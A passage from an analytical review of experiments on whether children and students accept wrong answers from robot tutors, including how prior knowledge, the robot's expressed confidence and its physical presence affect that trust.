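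*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions. Some participants saw answers from a fictional search engine with a built-in LLM. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still relied on some of the wrong answers.

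Some children may prefer a tutor that sounds certain. Ozturk and colleagues ran workshops in which 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots and chose how confident they should sound. Pupils aged 10 to 13 chose higher confidence than those aged 14 to 18, although the two groups had only 39 pupils in total and attended different workshops. Some of the younger pupils deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the pupils intended. A pupil who tells a researcher that she trusts a robot may therefore mean that it works as designed, rather than that she expects it to be right.

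### Whether rarer mistakes are easier to believe

As tutors become more accurate, pupils might believe a larger share of their remaining mistakes. A pupil who has heard her robot give a hundred correct answers has less reason to question the next one, and she gets less practice at catching mistakes.

Some evidence supports this. In the word-guessing game, most children accepted the first wrong answer from a partner that had been right until then. The adults who trusted the statistics chatbot less caught more of its errors. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people overestimated how accurate language models were and could not tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* concludes that inconsistent answers threaten users' trust more than their immediate performance, so consistent answers may keep trust high.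 A more direct test would compare the same mistake from a tutor that is wrong 10% of the time and one that is wrong 1% of the time, but none of these studies did that.

A more accurate tutor will usually leave pupils with fewer false beliefs, even if they believe a larger share of its mistakes. Let *e* be the share of a tutor's statements that are wrong and *b* the share of those mistakes that a pupil believes. The pupil picks up *e* × *b* false beliefs per statement. If *e* falls from 4% to 1%, *b* would have to more than quadruple for the total to rise. Since *b* cannot exceed 100%, this can happen only if *b* was below 25% to begin with. The adults learning statistics seem to have been misled much more often than that.

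Children who have stopped trusting a robot believe a smaller share of its mistakes, but they can still pick up more false beliefs from a very inaccurate robot because it makes many more mistakes. Suppose a robot is wrong in half of its statements and a pupil believes 18% of its mistakes, roughly the rate at which children in the word-guessing game still followed their partner after three mistakes. She would pick up 9 false beliefs per 100 statements. From a robot that is wrong 4% of the time, she would pick up only 3.2 even if she believed 80% of its mistakes, and she would learn far more true things.

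As models improve, pupils may believe a larger share of a tutor's mistakes even if they trust it no more than before, because better models get rid of the obvious mistakes first. Suppose a tutor gives a pupil six wrong sums in a month and agrees with four of her misconceptions. She believes two of the sums and all four misconceptions, which is 60% of the tutor's mistakes. A newer model gives her no wrong sums but still agrees with three misconceptions, and she believes all three. The number of mistakes she believes falls from six to three, but the share rises to 100%. An experiment that used only wrong sums would therefore underestimate the share of the newer tutor's mistakes that pupils believe.

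## Experiments in which a robot tutor gives pupils wrong answers

In four experiments, researchers had a robot give pupils wrong answers to real school questions. A language model made the mistakes by itself in one experiment, and the researchers planted them in the other three. Together, the experiments are the most direct evidence on whether children accept a robot's wrong answers more than its record warrants. The results look very uneven. In two experiments, pupils who already had the right answer accepted the robot's wrong one about one time in nine. In the other two, they did so about two thirds or three quarters of the time.

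### English pupils and the mistakes of GPT-3.5

*When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong* (Helal, Holthaus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a primary school in Hatfield, England, in 2023. The researchers put 29 questions from the Year 3 mathematics curriculum to GPT-3.5 and recorded its replies, 13 of which contained a mistake. Eight had a wrong answer and a wrong explanation, four had a right answer but a wrong explanation, and one gave only some of the possible answers. A current model would probably get nearly all of these questions right, but children's reactions to the mistakes are still informative.

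The researchers then brought a Pepper robot to 77 pupils from Years 3 to 5, in groups of no more than 20. Each group answered 20 questions. Pepper read each one aloud, the pupils wrote down their answers, and Pepper gave GPT-3.5's recorded reply. The pupils then marked one of five faces to show how correct they thought the reply was. The researchers counted the two lowest faces as rejection, the two highest as acceptance and the middle one as undecided.

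Pupils rejected 72% of the robot's wrong answers overall, and 81% when their own answer was right. The paper also includes counts for cases in which their own answer was wrong.

| Pepper's reply | Pupil's own answer | Accepted | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 23 (11%) | 18 (8%) | 176 (81%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 (18%) | 43 (18%) | 156 (64%) |
| Partly wrong | Right | 109 (62%) | 36 (20%) | 32 (18%) |
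| Partly wrong | Wrong | 21 (18%) | 28 (23%) | 71 (59%) |
| Right | Right | 497 (93%) | 14 (3%) | 22 (4%) |
| Right | Wrong | 101 (41%) | 39 (16%) | 108 (44%) |

Pupils whose own answer was wrong rejected 64% of Pepper's wrong answers and 44% of its right ones, so they were only about 20 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one. For pupils who had the question right, the gap was 77 points. A child who rejects any answer that differs from her own will catch many of a robot's mistakes, but she will also reject many of its corrections.

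The results for partly wrong replies are more worrying. Most of these replies combined a right answer with a wrong explanation, and pupils who had the right answer accepted 62% of the partly wrong replies. Pupils used the faces to judge Pepper's answer, so a child could fairly mark it as correct without believing the explanation. Still, few of these pupils objected. Knowing the right answer protected them well against wrong answers, but it seems to have given them little reason to examine the robot's explanation.

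GPT-3.5 also tended to make mistakes on questions that the children found hard. Pupils got 68% of the questions right when Pepper's reply was fully right, but 47% when it was wrong. If this is typical, a robot is more likely to make mistakes where pupils are least able to notice them. Older pupils were not noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers, although the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum. Pupils in Years 3, 4 and 5 rejected 72%, 73% and 72% of them respectively. Helal and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the robot may have distracted the older pupils.

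The procedure gave pupils good reason to be suspicious of Pepper. About 30% of its replies were wrong and another 19% partly wrong, so it made a mistake on about half the questions. After each mistake, it apologised and read out the right answer, and a researcher discussed the mistake with the class. Pupils were more accurate than the robot, answering correctly 60% of the time on their own. Children in the word-guessing game mostly stopped relying on a partner after two mistakes, and most of these pupils would have heard two within the first few questions. The paper doesn't separate early ratings from late ones, so it doesn't show how pupils treated Pepper's first mistake, before they knew that it made any.

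The pupils also never had to choose a final answer. They rated Pepper's reply on paper and moved on, so the experiment could not record whether they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The nearest equivalent is that pupils with the right answer marked Pepper's wrong one as correct 23 times out of 217.

### Tanzanian pupils and the sum 8 + 2

Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, tested a robot with a much better record. The 54 pupils, aged 12.7 on average, were in the final year of two state primary schools in Tanzania. Each sat with a NAO robot that spoke Swahili and used GPT-4 for its dialogue. The researchers gave the model the correct answer and the steps for every problem to keep it from making mistakes of its own.

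Five of the problems came from the national leaving examination, where only 18% to 37% of candidates had solved each one. In one problem, two children count oranges, one calling out the total after every five and the other after every nine, and the pupil has to find a number that both will call out. If a pupil got a problem wrong, the robot talked it through. The pupils' average score on similar problems rose from 1.13 out of 5 before the session to 2.86 afterwards, and they felt that the robot had helped them. There was no group without a robot, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

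The robot also asked four very easy questions: 8 + 2, 15 − 10, 10 × 3 and 6 ÷ 1. In a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils had answered all four similar questions correctly. The program made the robot disagree with whatever the pupil said, so when the pupil was right, the robot argued for a wrong answer. It claimed that 8 + 2 is 16 because two eights make 16, and that 6 ÷ 1 is 1 because there is only one person to divide the six among.

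Pupils gave up a right answer for the robot's wrong one in 26 of 216 cases, or 12%. Forty-one of the 54 pupils never did so, even though the robot argued with them over several turns. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that pupils "often accept robot-provided answers, even when recognised as incorrect".

Twelve per cent is still a lot for sums that pupils had got wrong only about 2% of the time in the written test. The rate is close to the 12-point fall in accuracy that Vollmer and colleagues saw in 2018 when younger children judged lines beside three robots. It is also almost the same as the 11% in Hatfield, although Helal and colleagues present their result as a promising sign and Rutatola and colleagues call theirs alarming.

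Rutatola and colleagues also report that three pupils "uncritically followed the robot" and changed all four answers. The paper's other figures imply that at least two of the three started with some wrong answers, which the robot corrected. All three were in a group where six pupils made 12 correct-to-wrong switches between them. Two of the six made one switch each, and the other four made at least two each. Those four therefore made 10 switches in total, so at most one of them can have made four.

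### Whether a robot peer misled more pupils than a robot tutor

Half the Tanzanian pupils met a robot that called itself Madam Mwajuma, said it was their teacher and stood slightly above their eye level. The other half met a seated robot that said it was ten years old, called the pupil a friend and said it was also learning. Rutatola and colleagues conclude that the peer robot was more persuasive, because 93% of the answers pupils changed with it went from right to wrong, compared with 57% with the tutor robot.

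Those percentages count only the answers that pupils changed. Pupils switched from right to wrong on 14 of 108 answers with the peer and 12 of 108 with the tutor, which is nearly the same. The tutor's percentage is lower only because its pupils also made nine other changes. Most of those nine were probably improvements, since the robot gave the correct answer whenever a pupil was wrong, and persuading pupils of correct answers should not make the tutor count as less persuasive.

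The comparison was also uneven, because the peer could argue for four rounds on each question and the tutor for three. Most pupils who met the peer thought of it as a tutor anyway, because it knew so much and kept helping them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a school could make a robot's mistakes less believable by presenting it as a fellow learner.

### Why some pupils gave up a right answer

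The pupils who had switched told interviewers that the robot had repeatedly been right about the hard problems, so they assumed it was right again and suppressed their doubts. One pupil had noticed that the robot praised right answers and corrected only wrong ones, so when it corrected this answer, the pupil concluded that the answer must be wrong.

This is sensible reasoning from the robot's record, but it failed because the researchers had made the robot reliable on the hard problems and unreliable on the easy ones. People rarely show this pattern, since someone who can solve an examination problem can nearly always add 8 and 2. Language models are less predictable in this way, and one that solves a problem correctly may still misread a child's working. A pupil who judges a robot by the hardest thing she has seen it do could trust it too much on a task it is worse at.

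Even so, a good record on word problems is not enough reason to doubt that 8 + 2 is 10, which a twelve-year-old can check on her fingers. If the pupils who switched came to believe the robot, they relied on it more than its accuracy warranted, and these are the clearest cases of overtrust in the four experiments. But some may have agreed without believing it, because they had to give their final answer to a robot that had just argued with them, and agreeing was the quickest way to move on. Tanzanian pupils are also used to treating a teacher as always right, according to research that Rutatola and colleagues cite. One pupil praised the robot for not using corporal punishment.

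Most pupils recognized the wrong answers, and many thought they were a deliberate check of their understanding. One said of a wrong suggestion, "I knew it was a test." Some pupils may have been less sure at the time than they claimed afterwards. Believing that the mistakes are deliberate also has a drawback, because it gives pupils no reason to trust the robot less the next time, when they may not know the answer.

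Nobody tested the pupils on the four sums again. The researchers told them about the deception straight after the experiment, and teachers went over the right answers. So the switches do not show that pupils kept any false beliefs, and it is unlikely that any pupil went on thinking that 8 + 2 was 16.

### Older students and wrong arguments about electric circuits

Older students gave up right answers far more often in two Swedish experiments, where the robot's arguments were much harder to refute. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 students with an average age of 17.7 discussed electric circuits with a Furhat robot after covering the theory in class. For each of eight statements, the student chose true or false on a screen, the robot gave its own answer with four arguments, and the student then chose a final answer. The robot followed a script and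 did not use an LLM. It argued for the right answer on six statements and the wrong one on two, and students got no feedback.

One of the wrong arguments concerned a blue bulb connected in series with a red and a yellow bulb, which were in parallel with each other. The robot correctly said that two bulbs in parallel have a lower combined resistance than either has alone. It then claimed that more current would pass through this pair than through the blue bulb, so the pair would shine brighter. In fact, the same total current passes through the blue bulb and the pair, but the pair splits it between two bulbs, so the blue bulb is the brightest if all three are identical. A student has to find one false step among several true ones, which is much harder than seeing that 8 + 2 is not 16.

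On the two statements where the robot was wrong, students first gave the right answer 45 times out of 80. In 34 of those 45 cases (76%), they changed to the wrong answer. The other 35 answers were wrong from the start, and students kept all of them after the robot supported them. By the end, 69 of the 80 answers were wrong.

The paper concludes that 30 of the 40 students showed little sense, because they ended up with the robot's answer on both statements. But that number includes students who had chosen the wrong answer before the robot spoke. Twenty-five students, still more than half, switched from a correct answer to a wrong one at least once.

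It is less clear how many students gave up something they knew, because many of the right answers they abandoned may have been lucky guesses. With only two options, random guessing would be right half the time, and these students were first right 56% of the time. The researchers had chosen the two statements as the easiest of the eight, based on a test a month earlier, but in the experiment students did better at first on the four statements of medium difficulty, getting 66% right.

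Students also gained more from following the robot than they lost.

| Statements | Right before the robot spoke | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Six on which the robot was right | 146 of 240 (61%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Two on which the robot was wrong | 45 of 80 (56%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| All eight | 191 of 320 (60%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |

Students and the robot disagreed 139 times, and the robot was right in 94 (68%) of these cases. A student who couldn't check the robot's arguments would have done best to give way every time. Students gave way 84% of the time. Afterwards, they rated how often the robot had been right, and their average answer corresponds to 78%, close to the true figure of 75%. They generally seem to have had a fair idea of how reliable the robot was, but were unable to tell when it was wrong.

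This experiment had the highest rate of pupils switching from correct to wrong answers, but it is weak evidence that they trusted the robot too much. A robot tutor can mislead most of a class on a particular point even when the class relies on it about as much as it should.

### A wrong answer in geometry

The results of the geometry experiment are harder to attribute to guessing. In it, 14 of the 22 students ended up agreeing with a Furhat robot that defended a wrong answer. The problem had three parts, all familiar from lessons, and the robot and student solved the first two together without trouble. The last part used the inscribed angle theorem, by which an angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at the edge that spans the same arc. With *a* as the angle at the edge and *Y* as the angle at the centre, the correct answer was *Y* = 2*a*, but the robot claimed that *Y* = 4*a*.

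One of two experimenters in the room chose the robot's lines from a prepared list, again without an LLM. The experimenters had told the students they were there to watch for technical problems and hand out a short questionnaire. Some of the robot's arguments appealed to logic, for instance that the solution had to take account of another angle, *b*, as well as *a*. Others appealed to the look of the drawing or to the robot's memory of the rule. The robot's claim that *a* and *b* were equal was true. If a student kept disagreeing, the robot eventually asked whether to go on with its solution or the student's.

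Before the robot made its claim, 21 of the 22 students had named the theorem, stated that *Y* was twice *a* or worked out the number. The remaining student did so during the argument. Three students still agreed with the robot straight away, and 11 agreed after a debate. Eight of those 11 had shown some agreement by the robot's second argument.

Some of them were probably persuaded. In a questionnaire about ten minutes later, before anyone had told them that the robot was wrong, most of those who had given in after a debate said that it had convinced them. Their trust in its mathematical knowledge had also risen during the argument, while the trust of those who resisted had fallen. Most of that difference had disappeared by the time of the questionnaire, although the question about trust was worded slightly differently there. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that students had briefly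 rated the robot more highly to justify siding with it.

The eight students who resisted had rated their mathematics ability higher beforehand, averaging 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for those who gave in after a debate. They also looked at the worksheet more, even before the disagreement, and took longer to reply when the robot first contradicted them. One pointed out that the size of an angle does not depend on how far out someone draws its arc. With so few students, all from one class and 19 of them male, these differences are only leads for later research.

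One of those leads was that students who used conversational AI more often were more likely to give in. The researchers predicted the same for the circuits experiment, and students with above-average experience of LLMs did follow the robot's wrong answers 71% more than the others. The researchers think that familiarity with AI makes people expect it to be right. Alternatively, students who are less sure of a subject may use chatbots more, and their uncertainty, rather than their use of AI, may lead them to follow the robot.

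### Whether sounding certain makes a robot more convincing

The circuits experiment also varied how certain the robot seemed. To sound certain, it talked faster, looked straight at the student and used phrases such as "I'm convinced that it's true." To sound uncertain, it talked more slowly, paused, tilted its head and said things like "I'm a little unsure but I think it is true." When students disagreed with the robot, they switched to its answer 94.4% of the time if it seemed certain, 82.6% if it seemed neutral and 71.4% if it seemed uncertain.

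These percentages cover only the four statements of medium difficulty, on which the robot always argued for the right answer. They correspond to 17 of 18 disagreements, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14. The experiment therefore shows that students were more willing to accept a correction from a robot that seemed certain. It does not show whether seeming certain makes a wrong answer more believable, because the robot always behaved neutrally on the two statements where it was wrong.

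The numbers are also small. If the robot's manner made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 of 18 against 10 of 14 would occur by chance about one time in seven. González-Oliveras and colleagues get a much clearer result from a statistical model that accounts for students' ability and the difficulty of the statements. The true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 23 points. The uncertain robot was also only mildly uncertain. Beforehand, 59 people watched clips of it and rated it 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral.

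Suppose that the effect is real and applies equally to wrong answers. A student disagrees with a robot 20 times, and the robot is right 19 times. If it always seems certain, she will accept about 18 of its right answers and has a 94% chance of accepting the wrong one. If it always seems uncertain, she will accept only 13 or 14 of the right answers, and her chance of accepting the wrong one falls to 71%. On average, she misses more than four corrections to avoid about a quarter of a mistake. Chatbots that always express doubt have the same problem.

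A robot that seemed uncertain only when it was wrong would avoid this loss, but it would need a way to detect when it was likely to be wrong. Even then, these figures suggest that students would accept most of its mistakes. González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that robots match their voice and expression to the reliability of what they say. This is good advice, but its value depends more on how accurately the model estimates its own reliability than on how well the robot expresses confidence or doubt.

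### How much prior knowledge protected pupils

The four experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain their results. In the table, "giving up a right answer" means switching to the robot's wrong answer or, in Hatfield, marking the robot's wrong answer as correct.

| Experiment | How well pupils knew the material | The robot's earlier record | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
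| Helal and colleagues: Year 3 mathematics, ages about 7 to 11 | Right on 60% of all questions | Mistakes on half the questions, each corrected aloud | 23 of 217 (11%) |
| Rutatola and colleagues: easy sums, average age 12.7 | Right on 98% of similar sums | Useful help with hard problems | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues: geometry, average age 16.5 | All showed some grasp of the solution | Two earlier steps solved together | 14 of 22 (64%) |
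| González-Oliveras and colleagues: circuits, average age 17.7 | Right on 56% of the two true-or-false statements | Right on six of eight, with no feedback | 34 of 45 (76%) |

The older students gave up right answers most often, but probably not because of their age. A right answer was not equally good evidence of knowledge in each experiment. A student who correctly picks "true" may have guessed, but a child who writes the correct result of a subtraction has almost certainly worked it out. Pupils in Hatfield and Tanzania could also check most of their answers during the exercise. The geometry students had to remember that one angle is twice another, a theorem few people can prove while a robot is disagreeing with them. Prior knowledge seems to protect pupils best when it lets them work out the answer again.

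The results within each experiment fit this only loosely. In Hatfield, pupils who had the right answer accepted 11% of Pepper's wrong answers, compared with 18% for those who did not. In geometry, six of the 11 students who both named the theorem and stated what it implied gave in to the robot, compared with eight of the other 11, a difference that could easily be chance. In the circuits experiment, students' ability had no measurable effect on how often they gave in. They resisted the robot in 24% of disagreements when it was wrong and 12% when it was right, but this difference was not statistically significant.

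The robot's record and behaviour probably mattered too. Pepper had lost much of its credibility within minutes, and it did not argue, so pupils could mark their sheets without defending their view. The other three robots had been helpful or correct, and they kept giving reasons until the pupil had to choose. But pupils kept most of their right answers even though the Tanzanian robot had a good record and argued for several rounds, so a good record and persistence were not enough when pupils could do the sum in their heads.

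All four experiments used material that pupils had already studied, but a tutor's main job is to teach new material, on which pupils have no right answer to defend. Three of the four teachers who observed the Tanzanian sessions said that pupils would be able to correct a robot, but only on problems they could already solve. The fourth thought that pupils would not correct it at all, because they believe that a robot knows everything. The experiments support the three teachers on easy sums, but on harder material even pupils who had shown that they knew the solution often failed to defend it.

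### No comparison without a robot

None of the four experiments compared the robot with a laptop or loudspeaker that gave similar pupils the same wrong answers and arguments. Every pupil in Hatfield met Pepper, every pupil in Tanzania met a NAO, and every student in Sweden met a Furhat. The results therefore cannot show whether the robot's body had an effect, although they are sometimes taken as evidence about robots in particular.

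The experiments' designs make it hard even to guess what effect the robot's body had. In Hatfield, a projector showed Pepper's replies on a screen while the robot spoke, so pupils could judge the text without paying much attention to the robot. The Tanzanian experiment compared a standing robot with a seated one, but also changed the robot's introduction and conversational style. Students gave way most often to Furhat, which is only a head on a table, and they might have done so just as often if they had read the same four arguments in a chat window.

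## Whether a physical body makes wrong answers more believable

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with children that tests whether a robot's body makes its mistakes more believable. Researchers would have to give similar pupils the same wrong answers with and without a robot in the room. Many other experiments compare robots with screens or voices, but most involved adults and few measured whether participants believed mistakes.

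Some studies measured whether people did what a robot asked, and others measured how much they learned. Neither outcome shows whether people believed something false. A girl may throw a book away because a robot tells her to, without thinking the book is worthless. She may also learn more from a robot because she watches it closely, even if she trusts it no more than her laptop.

### What a body adds to the words

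Unlike a chatbot, a humanoid robot is in the room with the pupil, has a roughly human shape, speaks aloud, and can look at her and gesture. Researchers can separate the effects of these features by keeping the words the same and changing as little else as possible.

| Alternative to the robot in the room | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Live video of the same robot | Presence in the room |
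| An animated character on a screen | Presence, plus any difference in looks and movement |
| The same voice from a loudspeaker | Presence, shape, gaze and gesture together |
| The same words as text | All of these, plus the voice |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human shape. Researchers need to compare two physically present robots that look different but say the same things. To isolate the effect of gaze and gesture, they can use one robot that moves in some sessions and stays still in others.

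Keeping the words the same is harder when an LLM writes them, because it may phrase its answer differently each time. A robot may also mishear a question that a pupil at a laptop would have typed. Pupils taught by the robot would then meet more mistakes and could end up with more false beliefs, even if its body made no mistake more believable. Researchers can avoid this by recording the replies beforehand, as Helal and colleagues did in Hatfield. A pupil can also reread text, so if she accepts fewer mistakes from a screen, she may have had more time to spot them.

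### Doing what a robot asks

Older experiments suggest that people are more willing to follow a robot's instructions when it is in the room. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011), adults moved books with a humanoid robot that was either beside them or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. But those in the same room were more likely to carry out an unusual request, which Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* as throwing books into the trash.

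People watching the video may have complied less because they could not tell what the robot was pointing at. Bainbridge and colleagues tested this by adding three-dimensional information to the video to make the gestures clearer. People were still less likely to comply, so presence itself seems to have mattered. However, an odd instruction is neither true nor false, so obeying it does not show that someone believed a false claim. They may have thought the robot had a good reason, or felt rude refusing something standing next to them.

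An experiment by Kiesler and colleagues in 2008 is somewhat closer to teaching. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* (Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues, 2012) reports that its participants were more likely to choose a healthy snack if they heard health advice from a robot in the room than if they got the same information from a video of the robot or an on-screen character. The advice was sound, so the result does not show that people would also have followed bad advice. All the groups may have believed the advice equally, with those in the room with the robot feeling more inclined to act on it.

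Kidd and Breazeal (2004) examined credibility more directly in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*. In a block-moving task, people rated a robot in the room as more credible and informative than an animated character on a screen. The robot and the character also looked different, so the robot's physical presence may not have been the reason.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experiments of this kind. Robots were more persuasive when they were in the room than when they were on a screen, and people also performed better. When the robot and a virtual character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them similarly. Li concluded that presence matters more than having a physical body. The review compared the direction of the results rather than pooling their sizes, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

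If Li is right, experiments that showed children a robot on video may underestimate how much children would trust a robot in the room. These experiments include the word-guessing game in which children followed NAO's first suggestion about as often as a woman's, and several of the others on selective trust. But the difference might be small, or might affect only what children do in front of the robot.

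More recent work suggests that physical presence may not change people's impressions of robots very much. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) analysed 34 experiments that compared robots in the room with robots on screens or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human-like people thought the robots were, how strongly they felt that another social being was present, or how engaged they were. The average participant was about 30 years old, and results varied a good deal between experiments.

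Esterwood and colleagues' finding is compatible with Li's review because most of the measures were questionnaires. They mention an earlier meta-analysis in which physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on self-reports. People may behave differently beside a robot without noticing, so a questionnaire could miss an effect of the robot's body.

It is still unclear whether a robot's physical presence makes children more compliant. The robots that children conformed to in Plymouth were all in the room, so Vollmer and colleagues could not tell how much the robots' bodies contributed to the conformity. Kwak and colleagues found that children felt significantly more empathy for a robot in the room than for its on-screen version, according to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users. But empathy is closer to social trust than to obedience,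 and a child can feel sorry for a robot she thinks is wrong.

### Learning from a robot or from a screen

A body could also help people learn. Leyzberg and colleagues tested this with 100 adults aged 18 to 40, mostly students at Yale. They solved four nonograms, logic puzzles where numbers beside a grid show how many squares to shade in each row and column. Three times during each puzzle, the computer paused the game and played a short recorded lesson on strategy. Some participants had the robot Keepon beside them, others saw a video of it, and others heard only its voice. Keepon is small, yellow and shaped like a snowman, so any advantage it had did not come from looking human.

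For most groups, the program chose lessons on skills the participant seemed to lack. One group heard randomly chosen lessons from the robot, and another had no lessons. The last puzzle was the first one rotated 90 degrees, so it required the same skills.

| Lessons | Average time on first puzzle (minutes) | Average time on last puzzle (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Robot in the room, random lessons | 13.8 | 10.3 |
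| Voice, chosen lessons | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Video of the robot, chosen lessons | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| Robot in the room, chosen lessons | 12.7 | 7.6 |

On the last puzzle, participants with the robot beside them were 1.1 minutes faster than those who saw it on video. The choice of lessons made a larger difference. Among participants taught by the robot, those who heard well-chosen lessons were 2.7 minutes faster than those who heard random ones. Even participants who heard well-chosen lessons from a voice did better than those who heard random ones from the robot.

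The robot's advantage over the video is less certain than reported. Leyzberg and colleagues report that a gap of this size on the last puzzle would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. Their published averages and spreads, with about 19 people in each group, imply a chance of more than 1 in 5. They also report that the robot group improved by 5.8 minutes between the first and last puzzles, but the average times in their table imply only 5.1. In all three groups with chosen lessons, participants reported understanding the lessons about equally well.

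Other experiments on learning have produced mixed results. Wedenborn, Wik and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of a physical robot on vocabulary learning*, taught Russian words to 15 people who knew no Russian, using a voice, an animated face on a screen and a physical robot head. Participants recalled significantly more with the physical robot, according to *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* (2026). By contrast, Kanero and colleagues (2021), in *When Even a Robot Tutor Zooms*, taught eight English words to 100 Turkish-speaking young adults over Zoom. Half saw and heard a NAO robot, half heard only a voice, and both groups learned equally well. Because the robot was on a screen, this experiment tested the effect of its appearance and gestures, not its physical presence. The result fits Li's view that a robot on a screen has little advantage.

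In *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*, Ackermann, Henke and colleagues (2025) studied 56 older students (average age nearly 18) who used a tutoring program called Betty's Brain. Some saw its characters only as robots on the screen, while others also had physical robots beside them. Having the physical robots was not significantly related to how well students did or how human-like they found the characters.

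Reviewers have often been more confident that a physical body gives a robot an advantage. In their 2018 review, *Social robots for education*, Belpaeme and colleagues attributed the success of robot tutors largely to their physical presence. Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and concluded that a body makes people's impressions of a robot more favourable and can improve task performance, particularly when the robot's role is above or below the person's. A tutor's role is above the pupil's. But both reviews cover many tasks and ages, so a general advantage may not apply to a school lesson.

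Direct comparisons with children provide weaker evidence that a physical body makes a difference. Antony and colleagues cite a study in which children aged four to six learned about as much from a robot, an adult and a tablet over two sessions, although they strongly preferred the robot. *Comparing Robot Embodiments in a Guided Discovery Learning Interaction with Children* (Kennedy et al., 2015) found no significant difference in learning between a real robot tutor and an on-screen one. Kennedy and colleagues also mention an earlier drumming game in which children performed better with a real robot than with a virtual one. A body may be more useful in drumming, where children have to keep time with a partner's movements, than in a lesson on fractions.

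*Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) compared a robot with a tablet in lessons for elementary school pupils. On a quiz about settling disputes between classmates, both groups improved by an average of 0.2 correct answers. This is weak evidence that the robot made no difference, because the statistics imply that only 12 children took part. With groups that small, the true difference could be almost one correct answer in either direction.

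*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (2026) has far more data, though on social and emotional skills rather than school subjects. It pooled 158 results for physical robots and 8 for virtual ones. Physical robots improved children's skills by 0.33 standard deviations and virtual robots by 0.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few results for virtual robots, the analysis could have missed a real advantage for either kind.

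Very young children are a partial exception. Children under three often fail to learn from a video what they learn easily in person, a gap psychologists call the video deficit. Flanagan and colleagues note that this gap shrinks with age. A physical robot might therefore teach a two-year-old words she would not learn from a screen, but this is a weak reason to expect the same benefit for a ten-year-old.

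### Believing wrong advice

Holbrook and colleagues came closest to testing whether a body makes bad advice more convincing. In a simulated drone mission, their 135 participants saw a rapid series of eight aerial images, each marked for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol had marked it. After hearing a robot agree or disagree, the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

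For about half the participants, the robot was RoboThespian, a life-size humanoid in the same room. The others saw a humanoid of the same height on a screen, so size did not favour the physical robot. The robot described itself as fallible but didn't say that its advice was random. It disagreed with people half the time, whether or not they were right.

Participants were right 72.1% of the time before the robot spoke. When it disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%. Since its advice was random, the robot was right in only about 28% of the disagreements, so participants would have done much better to ignore it. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between the physical robot and the one on the screen, though they had predicted that the physical one would have more. An experiment of this size could have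 missed a difference of several percentage points.

Those who gave in were about 49% confident in their first answer and about 48% confident in the robot's answer after adopting it, so they seem to have switched from one guess to another without necessarily being convinced. A pupil who doesn't know which of two bulbs is brighter may do the same.

The task also differs from a lesson in that the participants were adults, the symbols were gone by the time they had to decide, and nobody told them whether they had been right. But as in a lesson, they had little way of checking what the robot said, and they often deferred to it whether or not it was physically in the room.

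Human shape had a slightly clearer effect. In another experiment, Holbrook and colleagues compared several virtual robots, and people trusted the most human-like one modestly more than the least human-like one. *Talking body* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies and about 6,000 participants, which found that human-like qualities had a medium-sized positive effect on people's trust in robots. An on-screen character can also have a human face and voice, so a school would not avoid this effect by replacing its robot with an avatar.

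An earlier experiment on conformity gives another reason to doubt that the body matters much for belief. *Under Pressure* (Hertz and Wiese, 2018) compared how far adults conformed to groups of computers, robots and humans. According to González-Oliveras and colleagues, people were more likely to conform to humans when the aim was to fit in, but all three groups had a similar influence when people conformed because the others might know better.

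This difference makes sense because someone who wants to fit in cares about who is watching, and a group of people can disapprove of her in a way that a computer cannot. Someone who wants the right answer mainly needs to know how likely the informant is to be right, and a face and arms are poor evidence of that. If children respond in the same way, a robot's body should affect a pupil's answers most when she gives them aloud in front of it, and much less when she later writes down what she thinks. On new material, where she has no answer of her own, the body might hardly matter.

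The comparison is limited because it changed what kind of informant people were dealing with, whereas a school choosing between a robot and a laptop might use the same AI in both. More recent evidence also complicates the contrast between fitting in and being right. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) showed 354 people opinions from either an AI or other people, on either objective or subjective questions. The type of question did not significantly change how conformity to the AI compared with conformity to humans. People who reported feeling socially excluded conformed less to the AI, but not less to humans. The experiment took place online, so no participant met a robot.

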